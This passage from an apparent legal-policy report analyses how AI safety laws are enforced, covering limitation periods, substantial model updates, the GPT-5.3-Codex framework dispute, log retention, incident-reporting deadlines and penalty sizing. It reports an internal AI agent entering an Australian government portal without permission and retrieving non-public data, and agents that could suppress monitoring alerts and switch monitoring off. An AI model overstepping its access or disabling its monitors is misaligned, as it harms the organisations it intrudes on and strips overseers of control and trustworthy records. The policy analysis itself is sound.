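Section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code gives the government five years "from the date when the claim first accrued" to seek a federal civil penalty, unless Congress has provided otherwise. The clause that creates the FRONTIER bill's daily penalty sets no time limit, so the five-year limit would normally apply.

In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that those five years run from the date of the fraud, even if it was hidden, rather than from its discovery. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused two managers of an investment fund's adviser of secretly letting one investor make rapid trades in the fund while denying such trades to others. The trading ended in August 2002. The SEC said it discovered the fraud in late 2003, and it sued in April 2008, less than five years after the discovery but more than five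 years after the last trade. Its claim for penalties was therefore too late.

The Court reasoned that a discovery rule protects private victims, who have no reason to look for a fraud they do not suspect, whereas the SEC exists to look for fraud and can demand records to find it. Penalties punish wrongdoers rather than compensate victims, and the Court thought exposure to punishment should end at a definite time. It also foresaw difficulty in deciding when an agency with many offices and levels of staff "knew" something.

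These reasons fit AI regulators less well. An attorney general who enforces SB 53 has no inspectors inside the laboratories and receives no reports of lapses that don't cause a critical incident. Even so, a federal court would probably apply *Gabelli* to an AI penalty, because the Supreme Court was interpreting words in section 2462 that apply to all federal penalties.

A five-year limit would be long enough for most of the delays in the 2026 incidents, but state limits can be much shorter. Section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state one year to sue for a penalty created by statute, and SB 53 sets no other period. If that rule applies and the 2 March failure counts as a completed violation, the state would have to sue by 2 March 2027. The developer in the example reported on 10 June, so the attorney general would have less than nine months to investigate. If the developer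 had stayed silent for a year, the state could no longer seek a penalty for the original lapse.

Legislators can address this by adopting a discovery rule with an outer limit. The False Claims Act, under which the US government recovers money and penalties for fraud against it, allows six years from the violation or three years from the day the responsible official knew or should have known the facts, whichever is later, but never more than ten years from the violation. This kind of rule suits AI lapses particularly well because the developer's report gives the discovery a date. Starting the clock on that date mostly avoids the problem that troubled the Court in *Gabelli*, which was working out when an agency knew something. The rule also rewards prompt reporting, since a developer that reports earlier ends its exposure earlier. If the clock started at the violation instead, each month a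 developer stayed silent would leave the authority less time to act.

Courts can also suspend the limitations period while a defendant conceals the violation. *Gabelli* left this possibility open because the SEC had dropped that argument. The authority usually has to show that the developer acted to hide the facts and that reasonable diligence would not have revealed them. Silence alone is often insufficient unless the law required the developer to speak, and the state laws do not require it to report a lapse that leads to no critical incident. A false public statement that monitoring was complete would be much stronger evidence of concealment. Suspension is therefore of little use against a developer that never looked for violations and so had nothing to hide.

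An authority and a developer can also agree to pause the deadline for filing suit. The developer can then explain itself before being sued, and the authority can wait in case the known facts change, as they did when Anthropic revised its first account of its test incidents. The agreement should list the suspected violations and the dates that don't count toward the deadline, and it should require the developer to keep all related records. This works only if the developer cooperates. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. When a developer doesn't cooperate, the authority should file before the earliest plausible deadline and refine the violation dates afterwards.

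### When an update becomes a new model

Whether an update counts as a new model matters because new models bring new duties. SB 53's duty to publish a release report also covers "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted by Goodwin). The Act does not define how much change is substantial. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide, so each company can set its own test.

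The FRONTIER bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of model weights, and a new feature. The definition is partly circular, because the main reason to ask whether a change is substantial is to find out whether the developer must do a new assessment. It also focuses on deployment. If a developer retrained a model, made it much better at hacking, and offered it through the same website at the same price, an enforcer would have to argue that it was a new model or that the added ability was a new feature. The bill would give an Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write more exact criteria, which could close that gap.

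The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start from the opposite position. They treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle. As a rough guide, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

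Because the provider's duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, the Commission can ask about the risks of an update without first proving that it created a new model, which makes some late cases easier. Kodama and Chen quote the guidelines' warning that providers outside the Code of Practice may face more requests for information, including about modifications made over a model's lifetime. But treating every update as part of the same model can also help a provider. A model on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, and a heavily updated version could arguably keep that later date.

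Many small updates are a hard case for both approaches. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a test of dangerous hacking skills, and its developer treats an update as substantial if it adds at least 10 percentage points to that score. The developer releases twelve monthly updates that each add 2 points. The model ends the year at 44%, more than double its starting score, although no update came near the threshold.

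Whether an update triggers an assessment depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose each update adds a gain of d and the threshold is θ. If d is below θ, comparing each update with the one before it never triggers an assessment. Comparing it with the last fully assessed version triggers one after θ/d updates, rounded up. In the example, that happens at the fifth update, at 30%, and again at the tenth, at 40%. This second method also gives an enforcer a clear date for the violation, because a developer that releases the fifth update without an assessment breaches its duty that day.

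The American state laws and the FRONTIER bill add compute from later fine-tuning to that from the original training run when determining whether a model is large enough to regulate. But none of them expressly adds up successive changes to determine whether a modification is substantial. The EU's one-third guide has a similar weakness for outside modifiers if each modification counts alone. Three modifications that each use 30% of the original compute would all fall below one-third, although together they would use 90%.

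Kodama and Chen explain that signatories of the EU Code can also skip the independent external evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. An investigator who finds this claim in an old file should check which earlier model the developer used for comparison and whether anyone had fully assessed it. Even if each model in a series resembles the one before it, the latest may be very different from the one that evaluators examined.

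### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 concerned the wording of a safety framework. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the Act took effect. In the accompanying report, OpenAI said this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

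Within days, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that these safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group read the framework as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity.

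OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report released with the model was meant to clarify it.

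The two sides agreed on the duty, the date, the model and the rating, so nearly everything depended on the wording. Under The Midas Project's reading, the state would only have to show that OpenAI treated the model as High and did not put the safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule autonomy out, because an earlier and weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it would help OpenAI in a penalty case, because the state has to prove the violation.

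A court would have to decide who benefits if the framework is unclear. Defendants in penalty cases can usually argue that they lacked fair notice of what the law required, but contract law often reads an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The contract approach seems to fit better here, because OpenAI wrote the text and could have changed it at any time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. He did not find the text ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same view.

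OpenAI's clarification also raises the question of which version of the framework applied. If the statement in the model's report only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI complied on its own reading. If it materially changed the meaning, OpenAI had to publish and justify it as a change to the framework. A developer should not get the benefit of an amendment by adding a sentence to another document on launch day.

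Even the occurrence date is not certain. In a July follow-up, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) described the disputed protections as safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. If the duty applied to internal use, any breach would have begun when OpenAI's staff started using the model widely, which may have been before the public release. If it began before 1 January 2026, SB 53 could cover only the part of the breach after that date.

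In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The formal investigation it announced in September 2026 was into a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a subpoena to OpenAI at the start of October. The state sued on 16 November.

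The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and failed to comply with its own internal policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found. By mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims, and the attorney general had announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex.

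The suit could still influence later framework cases. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so the state can use it to enforce duties from other statutes. It also allows four years to sue. If the one-year limit applies to SB 53 and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex was a completed violation, the state has until 5 February 2027 to seek a penalty under SB 53.

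### Rewritten frameworks and conduct before fines

A developer may change its framework between the lapse and the audit that finds it. The fair rule is to judge each day's conduct by the version in force that day. A developer should not be penalized under a stricter later version for conduct that was permitted at the time, or excused for breaking a promise because it later loosened its framework. Loosening the framework does not make the law milder, since the law still requires developers to keep the promises in force. This answers European developers who might invoke the principle that a defendant benefits from a later, milder law.

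This rule could let a developer shorten a lapse on paper by amending its framework partway through. Suppose the company in the monitoring example, having noticed the failure on 11 May, rewrites its framework on 20 May to promise monitoring only "where appropriate". If the new text takes effect at once, the lapse ends after 79 days instead of 114, although the unmonitored tests continue as before. With 30 days to publish the change, the company could wait until 19 June to tell anyone. Legislators could prevent this by making any change that weakens a promise take effect only on publication. Until they do, an enforcer should require proof of when the company adopted the new text, such as a dated approval, and should treat an amendment made just after the company discovered a lapse as evidence of what it knew.

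The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. An EU provider that broke its duties in the year before that date acted unlawfully and had warning that fines were coming. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and EU courts apply similar protection to heavy administrative fines. It is therefore safer for the Commission to fine only for days from that date on. If a lapse began on 2 June 2026 and was repaired on 1 September, the fine would cover 30 of the 91 days. The Commission could still use the earlier 61 days as evidence that the provider was negligent.

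Gallagher writes that, a week after setting the 50% limit, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the MASK test, and that the company thought the limit did not apply to a coding model. The release came in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it could not itself violate the Act. If the model was still in use in January 2026 under the same framework, California could argue that the violation was continuing rather than completed, and that it extended into the period the law covers.

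Changes in coverage also need a transitional rule. The FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary raise the size thresholds that determine which developers and models it covers, but a new threshold would apply only to obligations that arise after it takes effect. A developer no longer covered because the threshold rose would still be liable for its earlier violations.

### The records that make a case provable

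None of these steps works if the developer has deleted the evidence. The state laws protect published documents and audit reports better than they protect logs. The FRONTIER bill treats documents the same way, but it would also require developers to send the government unredacted copies of what they publish. Kodama and Chen report that the EU Code requires signatories to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. That helps only once somebody has recognised an incident, and lapses found late have often gone unrecognised until then.

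To date a lapse and assign it to a model, an investigator needs at least:

- every version of the framework, with the dates on which the company adopted and published it;
- a release log that records which model, instructions and filters were in use at each moment, inside the company as well as outside;
- a stored copy of each deployed or widely tested model, with the software needed to run it;
- evaluation records, including the tasks, settings, raw results and the decision that followed;
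- logs of test runs and monitoring alerts, each tied to an exact model version;
- messages and tickets that show who first noticed a problem and whom they told.

Storing models is fairly cheap because they take up little space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, so about 25,000 copies would fit in the space needed for the 50 petabytes of agent records that OpenAI is reviewing. Security is a greater concern because thieves could target each stored copy, so developers should keep old weights encrypted and offline. Logs take up far more space and may contain users' personal data, which companies can't legally keep without a good reason. As a compromise, companies could reasonably keep complete records of high-risk tests and security alerts but only samples of ordinary use, and stop all deletion as soon as they suspect a lapse.

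The retention period has to cover the lapse as well as the time allowed for a suit. If a lapse lasts two years and the authority has five years from its end to sue, the oldest relevant log will be seven years old on the last day to sue. If developers were allowed to delete each log after five years, they could destroy the evidence that shows how the lapse began and establishes the occurrence date.

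Developers also have to protect their logs from their models. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. When agents can do this, a gap in the logs might mean that nothing happened, that a system failed, or that a model removed the record. To tell these apart, the developer needs a second copy of the logs on a system that the model cannot alter.

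## When the reporting deadline starts and how a late report is judged

A reporting deadline has a length and a trigger, the event that starts the clock. The trigger can matter more than the length in deciding whether a report is late. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare intrusion would have been 80 days late if the clock had started with the intrusion, but on time if it had started when OpenAI finished checking the facts.

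### What each trigger rewards

The reporting period can start when an incident occurs, when the developer learns of it, when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, or when a careful developer would have known.

If the deadline runs from when an incident occurs, the start date is simplest to prove and developers have a reason to watch their models constantly. But developers can't report an incident they haven't found. A developer that discovers a January incident in August would already be about seven months late, and reporting it would mean confessing to a violation it could no longer avoid.

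An actual-knowledge rule is fairer to developers that look for incidents, because they always get the full reporting period. It also benefits developers that don't look, because the deadline never starts if their staff never read the logs. Even a company that has found something can keep investigating and claim that it only suspects an incident. The word "discovering" in California's law could support that argument.

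Under a reasonable-belief rule, a company can't put off reporting until it is certain. If an engineer writes up an intrusion on Monday, the reporting period starts on Monday, even if the legal department is still asking questions on Friday. However, the rule still gives a company a reason not to look for violations, because a company that doesn't read its records has no facts on which to base a belief.

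A "should have known" rule is meant to remove that reason. The earlier comparison between searching and staying ignorant can be extended to test it. Let π be the probability that the logs contain a reportable incident, and let F now cover all the costs that follow once it comes to light, such as claims and an investigation. The rule adds a late-report penalty L if outsiders find the incident first, which happens with probability q. Reading the logs, at a cost of c, is then the cheaper choice if

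qL > c/π + (1 − q)F.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an incident has occurred, searching for it costs $100,000, and finding it leads to another $1 million in costs. If outsiders find one incident in five, the penalty L has to exceed $5 million, which is five times the maximum that the state laws set for a first violation. If they find one in two, L only has to exceed $1.4 million. The rule therefore does little on its own when outsiders rarely detect incidents. The calculation also assumes that the authority can always prove what a careful developer would have found, but there is no settled standard for how quickly a developer should read its logs.

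A should-have-known rule also shares a flaw with the occurrence trigger, because a developer that finds an old incident may learn that its deadline passed weeks ago. Legislators can avoid this by creating two separate duties. One would require developers to review the logs of high-risk tests within a set time, such as 14 days. The other would require them to report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it occurred. A developer that reviewed its logs late would be liable for the delay, but it would still have 72 hours to report any incident it found.

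The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report them, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. Those sources would not have revealed the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI found in its own records.

### The Medicare intrusion

According to Information Age's timeline of the tabled documents, an internal OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without permission early on 19 June, Australian time. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data.

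The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) summarises. OpenAI said its models had also accessed systems at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. It said it had found no evidence that the models reached individual patient or client records.

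OpenAI and the Australian government both missed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI began reviewing old training and evaluation runs only after the Hugging Face attack in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, which roughly matches the company's statement that it identified the activity in mid-August.

At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, offering to brief the agency's security teams and provide evidence. The email came 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI's internal write-up. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email. It does not say whether Altman knew of the incident when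 they met.

The agency then added to the delay. Staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox at 2.12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it. After the weekend they began checking whether the reported weakness was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

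News of the incident reached the prime minister's office 38 days after OpenAI wrote it up. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and the government for nine. The agency's delay does not excuse OpenAI's, and OpenAI probably contributed to the agency's delay. Although its own model had already broken in, the company called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent its report to a mailbox meant for tips about weaknesses. Staff then handled the report much like a tip.

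OpenAI's emailed notice also seems to have contained an error, despite weeks of checking. In the email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but in a statement less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. Unless OpenAI used the word in two senses, the email was wrong on a point that affects an agency's response, because the agency has to replace credentials that an intruder has seen.

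The agency confirmed the weakness about four days after opening the email. Comparing this with OpenAI's four weeks is not quite fair, since the email told the agency where to look. Still, the agency's speed is a good argument for early notice, because the owner of a computer system can often check what happened to it faster than the developer can.

### The inquiry and what followed

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the intrusion public on 24 September and announced a task force and a forensic investigation. Early official statements, like OpenAI's, were subject to change. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Marles as saying that the agents' dealings with the other three bodies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Just over a week later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had obtained historical non-public data from a New South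 Wales government website, according to The News International.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he explained the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

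By then OpenAI was working backwards through its records month by month, using AI models that ran on about 7,000 dedicated processors. The company said it now leans towards notifying an organisation whenever a model's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information may have been public. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had found no Australian cases beyond those already known.

OpenAI has faced no penalty in Australia. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could currently decide whether to notify anyone. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

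On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, but it did not publish the full report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. A bill should follow in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wants a new regulator with the power to penalise developers that do not notify it "rapidly". Parliament will have to replace that word with a number of hours or days and decide which event starts the deadline.

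### The same notice under four triggers

The table below compares the triggers using the Medicare dates, with a 72-hour deadline and the email of 10 September treated as the report. The should-have-known row assumes that a careful developer would have read the relevant logs within a week.

| Trigger | Clock starts | Report due | Lateness on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 19 June | 22 June | 80 days |
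| Should have known | 26 June | 29 June | 73 days |
| Reasonable belief | 12 August at the latest | 15 August at the latest | At least 26 days |
| Actual knowledge | Between 12 August and 10 September, depending on how sure the company must be | Between 15 August and 13 September | Up to 26 days, or none |

The range in the last row is a strong reason to start the deadline at reasonable belief rather than actual knowledge. Under an actual-knowledge standard, OpenAI could argue that it did not know until it had validated the facts, which would let a company decide when its own deadline begins. Reasonable belief is also easier for the authority to prove, because a written account by the company's security team is much better evidence of reasonable belief than of certainty.

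If a 15-day deadline had started on 12 August, the notice would have been 14 days late instead of 26. These figures are hypothetical because no reporting law clearly covered the event. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and the intrusion probably fell outside its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The EU rules might not have applied either, because an internal research model that entered an Australian portal may have had no connection with the European market.

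An Australian law based on the review's recommendation would fit the event better, because an agent's intrusion is plainly a cyber incident. But Bot Mutiny notes that Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

Australia's privacy law shows the drawback of a long deadline. It gives organisations 30 days to assess whether a suspected breach of personal data is serious enough to report. The law did not apply to the Medicare portal's aggregate data, but 30 days from 12 August would have ended on 11 September, so OpenAI's email would have arrived a day before the deadline. Services Australia has often missed even that deadline. National auditors found that it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

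### Whose knowledge counts

A law that starts the reporting deadline when "the developer" knows of a violation leaves open which employees' and contractors' knowledge counts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, where feasible. European guidelines treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first.

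The Irish Data Protection Commission applied that test to Twitter in December 2020. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected posts public. An outside researcher reported the bug on 26 December 2018 through a programme that contractors ran for Twitter's American parent company. On 3 January 2019, the parent's lawyers decided to treat it as a possible data breach. Staff then failed to add the data protection officer to the internal ticket. The Dublin subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users' data, heard about the breach on 7 January and reported it the next day.

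Twitter argued that the 72 hours began on 7 January, which would have made the report two days early. The commission decided that the subsidiary should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, so the report was due on 6 January and came two days late. A company could not delay the start of the 72 hours because its own arrangements for passing on information had failed. The commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting late and keeping poor records of the breach.

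The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view of the travel site Booking.com, announcing a €475,000 fine in 2021. Criminals had tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their login details, then used those details to reach the data of more than 4,000 customers. A hotel alerted Booking.com by 13 January 2019. The employee who dealt with the hotel did not pass the warning to the security team until the end of the month, and the company reported the breach on 7 February. The authority counted from 13 January and found the report 22 days late.

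AI regulators could adopt the same approach. In the dispute over what OpenAI knew in May 2026, it would favour counting the knowledge of the team that saw agents take forbidden actions, even if senior managers did not understand the extent of the activity. It would also cover contractors such as Irregular, because a developer that pays another company to run its tests should not gain extra time when that company is slow to tell it about a problem.

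Large developers employ thousands of people, and not everything an employee notices should start the deadline. An engineer who sees one odd line in a log does not have a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A workable rule would count the knowledge of anyone whose job includes security, testing or incident response, and give other staff a day or two to pass on a warning. The Irish commission did something like this when it counted the deadline from the lawyers' assessment, which came eight days after the researcher's report.

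Neither regulator had to decide whether an automated flag starts the reporting clock. AI models now read most of the logs, and they flag far more records than people can check at once. Anthropic's first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million. If each flag started a 72-hour clock, developers would have a reason to make their monitors less sensitive. But if the clock started only when a person read the flag, they could delay it by leaving flags unread. Legislators could instead set a time for a person to check serious flags, say seven days, and start the reporting clock once a flag is checked or the seven days run out.

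### Why lateness needs its own penalty

Ireland and the Netherlands fined the two companies only for how they handled their reports, not for Twitter's bug or the theft of the hotels' login details. AI laws should likewise treat reporting violations separately from the underlying ones. After an incident, a developer can no longer prevent it but can still choose when to report it, and a penalty affects that choice only if it depends on the date of the report.

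If an authority treats lateness only as a reason to increase the penalty for the underlying lapse, a developer whose lapse was small risks little by not reporting it. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare intrusion minor, and nobody has established that OpenAI broke a binding safety rule by running the test as it did. If it broke no rule, there would be no fine to increase, however long the company waited to report.

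Late notice also causes harm of its own. The weakness in the Medicare portal stayed open for at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have exploited it. Late reporting is also often easier to prove than the underlying breach, because the authority mainly needs the awareness date and the report date. To prove a breach of a framework, it may need the right versions of the framework and the model, as well as months of logs.

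Developers can fairly object to being penalized twice for one mistake. The objection is strongest when the same fault causes the lapse and hides it, as when monitoring fails and nobody sees what a model does afterwards. A reasonable-belief trigger largely resolves this objection, because the developer faces no penalty for lateness until somebody at the company has the facts. In the earlier monitoring example, a late-reporting charge could cover only the time after the engineer noticed, and only if the law required a report.

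The penalty for a late report has to grow with the delay. If it were flat, a developer that had missed the deadline by one day would face the same penalty whether it reported that afternoon or a year later, so it might as well wait and hope that nobody finds out.

The authority also has to judge the reasons for a delay. The GDPR requires a company that reports after 72 hours to explain why, and the regulator can check that explanation against the company's internal messages. Some reasons require the company to stay silent, such as a police request not to alert a suspect. Unfinished work doesn't. OpenAI told Australia that it had been validating the facts, but it could have sent a two-line warning and continued validating them. Kwon conceded most of this in his testimony, and other developers will find it hard to defend the same delay now that the case is well known.

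### Prompt reports that leave things out

A strict deadline can lead a developer to send a report that is on time but nearly useless. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said an incident report must be timely, complete and addressed to the right place, and that OpenAI's met none of these requirements. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits even though its report was timely.

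On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A federal order required Cruise to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within a day and to send an update after ten days. Cruise's first report, filed on 3 October, described the collision but left out the dragging, although employees already knew about it. The ten-day update also left it out.

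Cruise also met regulators on 3 October. Lawyers Cruise later hired to examine its conduct found that its staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show what had happened. The internet connection was poor, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, citing among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the vehicle's safety. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal safety agency. It also admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

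An early report can omit something because the developer does not yet know it or because it has chosen not to mention it. Only the second is misconduct, so an authority judging an incomplete report needs to know what the staff knew on the day they filed it. The same question applies to OpenAI's email. If the company learned of the credentials after 10 September, it should have corrected the notice quickly. If its security team had already recorded them by then, the email was misleading as well as late. The public documents do not show which is true.

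### Reporting in stages

Letting developers send a short notice first and complete it later largely answers the usual objection to a short deadline, which is that the facts are unclear at first. That objection is reasonable if the law requires one complete report. The GDPR allows companies to supply information in phases, and the EU's Code of Practice already bases its whole procedure on stages.

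If the Code had applied to the Medicare intrusion and the intrusion had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report would have been due within five days. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August and send an update by 14 September. It would have had slightly more time to investigate than it took, and the authority would have known 24 days earlier. The injured agency would also have known 24 days earlier if the law had required that it receive a copy.

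The first notice should ask only for things a developer can know within 72 hours:

- what the model appears to have done, and when;
- when someone at the company first saw evidence of it, and who that was;
- which organisations it may have affected, and whether the company has warned them;
- whether the activity or the weakness behind it is still continuing;
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions at any hour.

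The explanation of the cause can come after the first report. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists what a developer is expected to report under the Code, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Anthropic did roughly what a rule with staged reporting would require when it warned the injured companies first and revised its explanation weeks later.

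Cruise's ten-day update shows that requiring reports in stages doesn't by itself produce candour. The law should require the developer to correct a report within a few days of learning that it is wrong, and each correction should give the date the developer learned the new fact. An honest early mistake should carry no penalty if the developer corrects it on time. Otherwise, lawyers will advise developers to put as little as possible in the first notice.

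Early notices will include false alarms, and a regulator that receives hundreds of notices may miss a serious one. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice a single email. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a paper based on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory reporting thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reporting. Combining them would help regulators notice serious incidents. Developers would have to report those incidents by a deadline, and could send doubtful cases and near misses through a separate channel that staff read less urgently.

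Governments also have to give developers somewhere to send an urgent notice. The Future of Life Institute compared company policies up to October 2025 and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had contacts at the relevant agencies and a procedure for reaching them within 24 hours. A law could require every large developer to have such contacts and the same kind of procedure. It could also require the authority to staff one address around the clock and confirm each notice on receipt. A notice would count as given when the developer sent it to that address. If no confirmation came within a few hours, the developer would have to telephone the authority.

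## Setting the size of the penalty

A fine deters a lapse only if the developer expects to lose more from the fine than it gains from the lapse. Before choosing an amount, the authority therefore has to estimate what the lapse was worth to the developer and how likely anyone was to catch it.

### The basic deterrence rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People do it if they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time and money. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, express this as a condition. If a violation gains the violator G, the authority penalizes it with probability p and the fine is F, the violator pays pF on average. A violator who is indifferent to risk goes ahead if G is greater than pF, so the fine deters only if

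F ≥ G/p.

Suppose a developer skips a promised four-week evaluation, releases its model a month early and earns an extra $20 million in profit. If it has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine must be at least $80 million to cancel the expected gain. A fine of $20 million would leave the developer with $15 million of the extra profit on average, because it would pay the fine only one time in four.

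Less frequent audits lower p, the probability of detection, and so raise the fine needed. Suppose that only audits can reveal the skipped evaluation, that the evidence lasts six months, and that an audit during that time has a 50% chance of finding it.

| Time between audits | Probability of detection | Minimum fine for a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | $27 million |
| 6 months | 50% | $40 million |
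| 1 year | 25% | $80 million |
| 2 years | 12.5% | $160 million |

If the developer pays late, the fine must be larger still, because the developer can invest its gain in the meantime. If it earns 10% a year and pays three years after the lapse, the fine must be about $106 million, rather than $80 million, to have the same effect.

Many lapses are accidental. The rule still applies, because a developer chooses how much to spend on preventing them. In these cases, its gain is the money it saved by spending too little on prevention.

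### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

A fine of G/p, the gain from a lapse divided by the chance of detecting it, is meant to make every lapse unprofitable. Economists often prefer to divide the harm by p instead, so that people break a rule only when they gain more than others lose. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, found that this method also works better when courts make errors. If someone gains $1,000 from an act and a court assesses the gain at $950, a fine equal to the assessed gain leaves a profit of $50, so the person goes ahead even if the act does $200,000 of harm. A fine based on harm would still deter the act if the court underestimated the harm by half.

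They tested this on a hypothetical population of one million people whose gains and harms ranged evenly from $1 to $100. When each estimate was off by at most $1 and violators knew the errors in advance, gain-based fines reduced social welfare by 32% from its best possible level, while harm-based fines reduced it by less than 1%. Even when errors in estimating harm reached $25, harm-based fines reduced welfare by only 4%.

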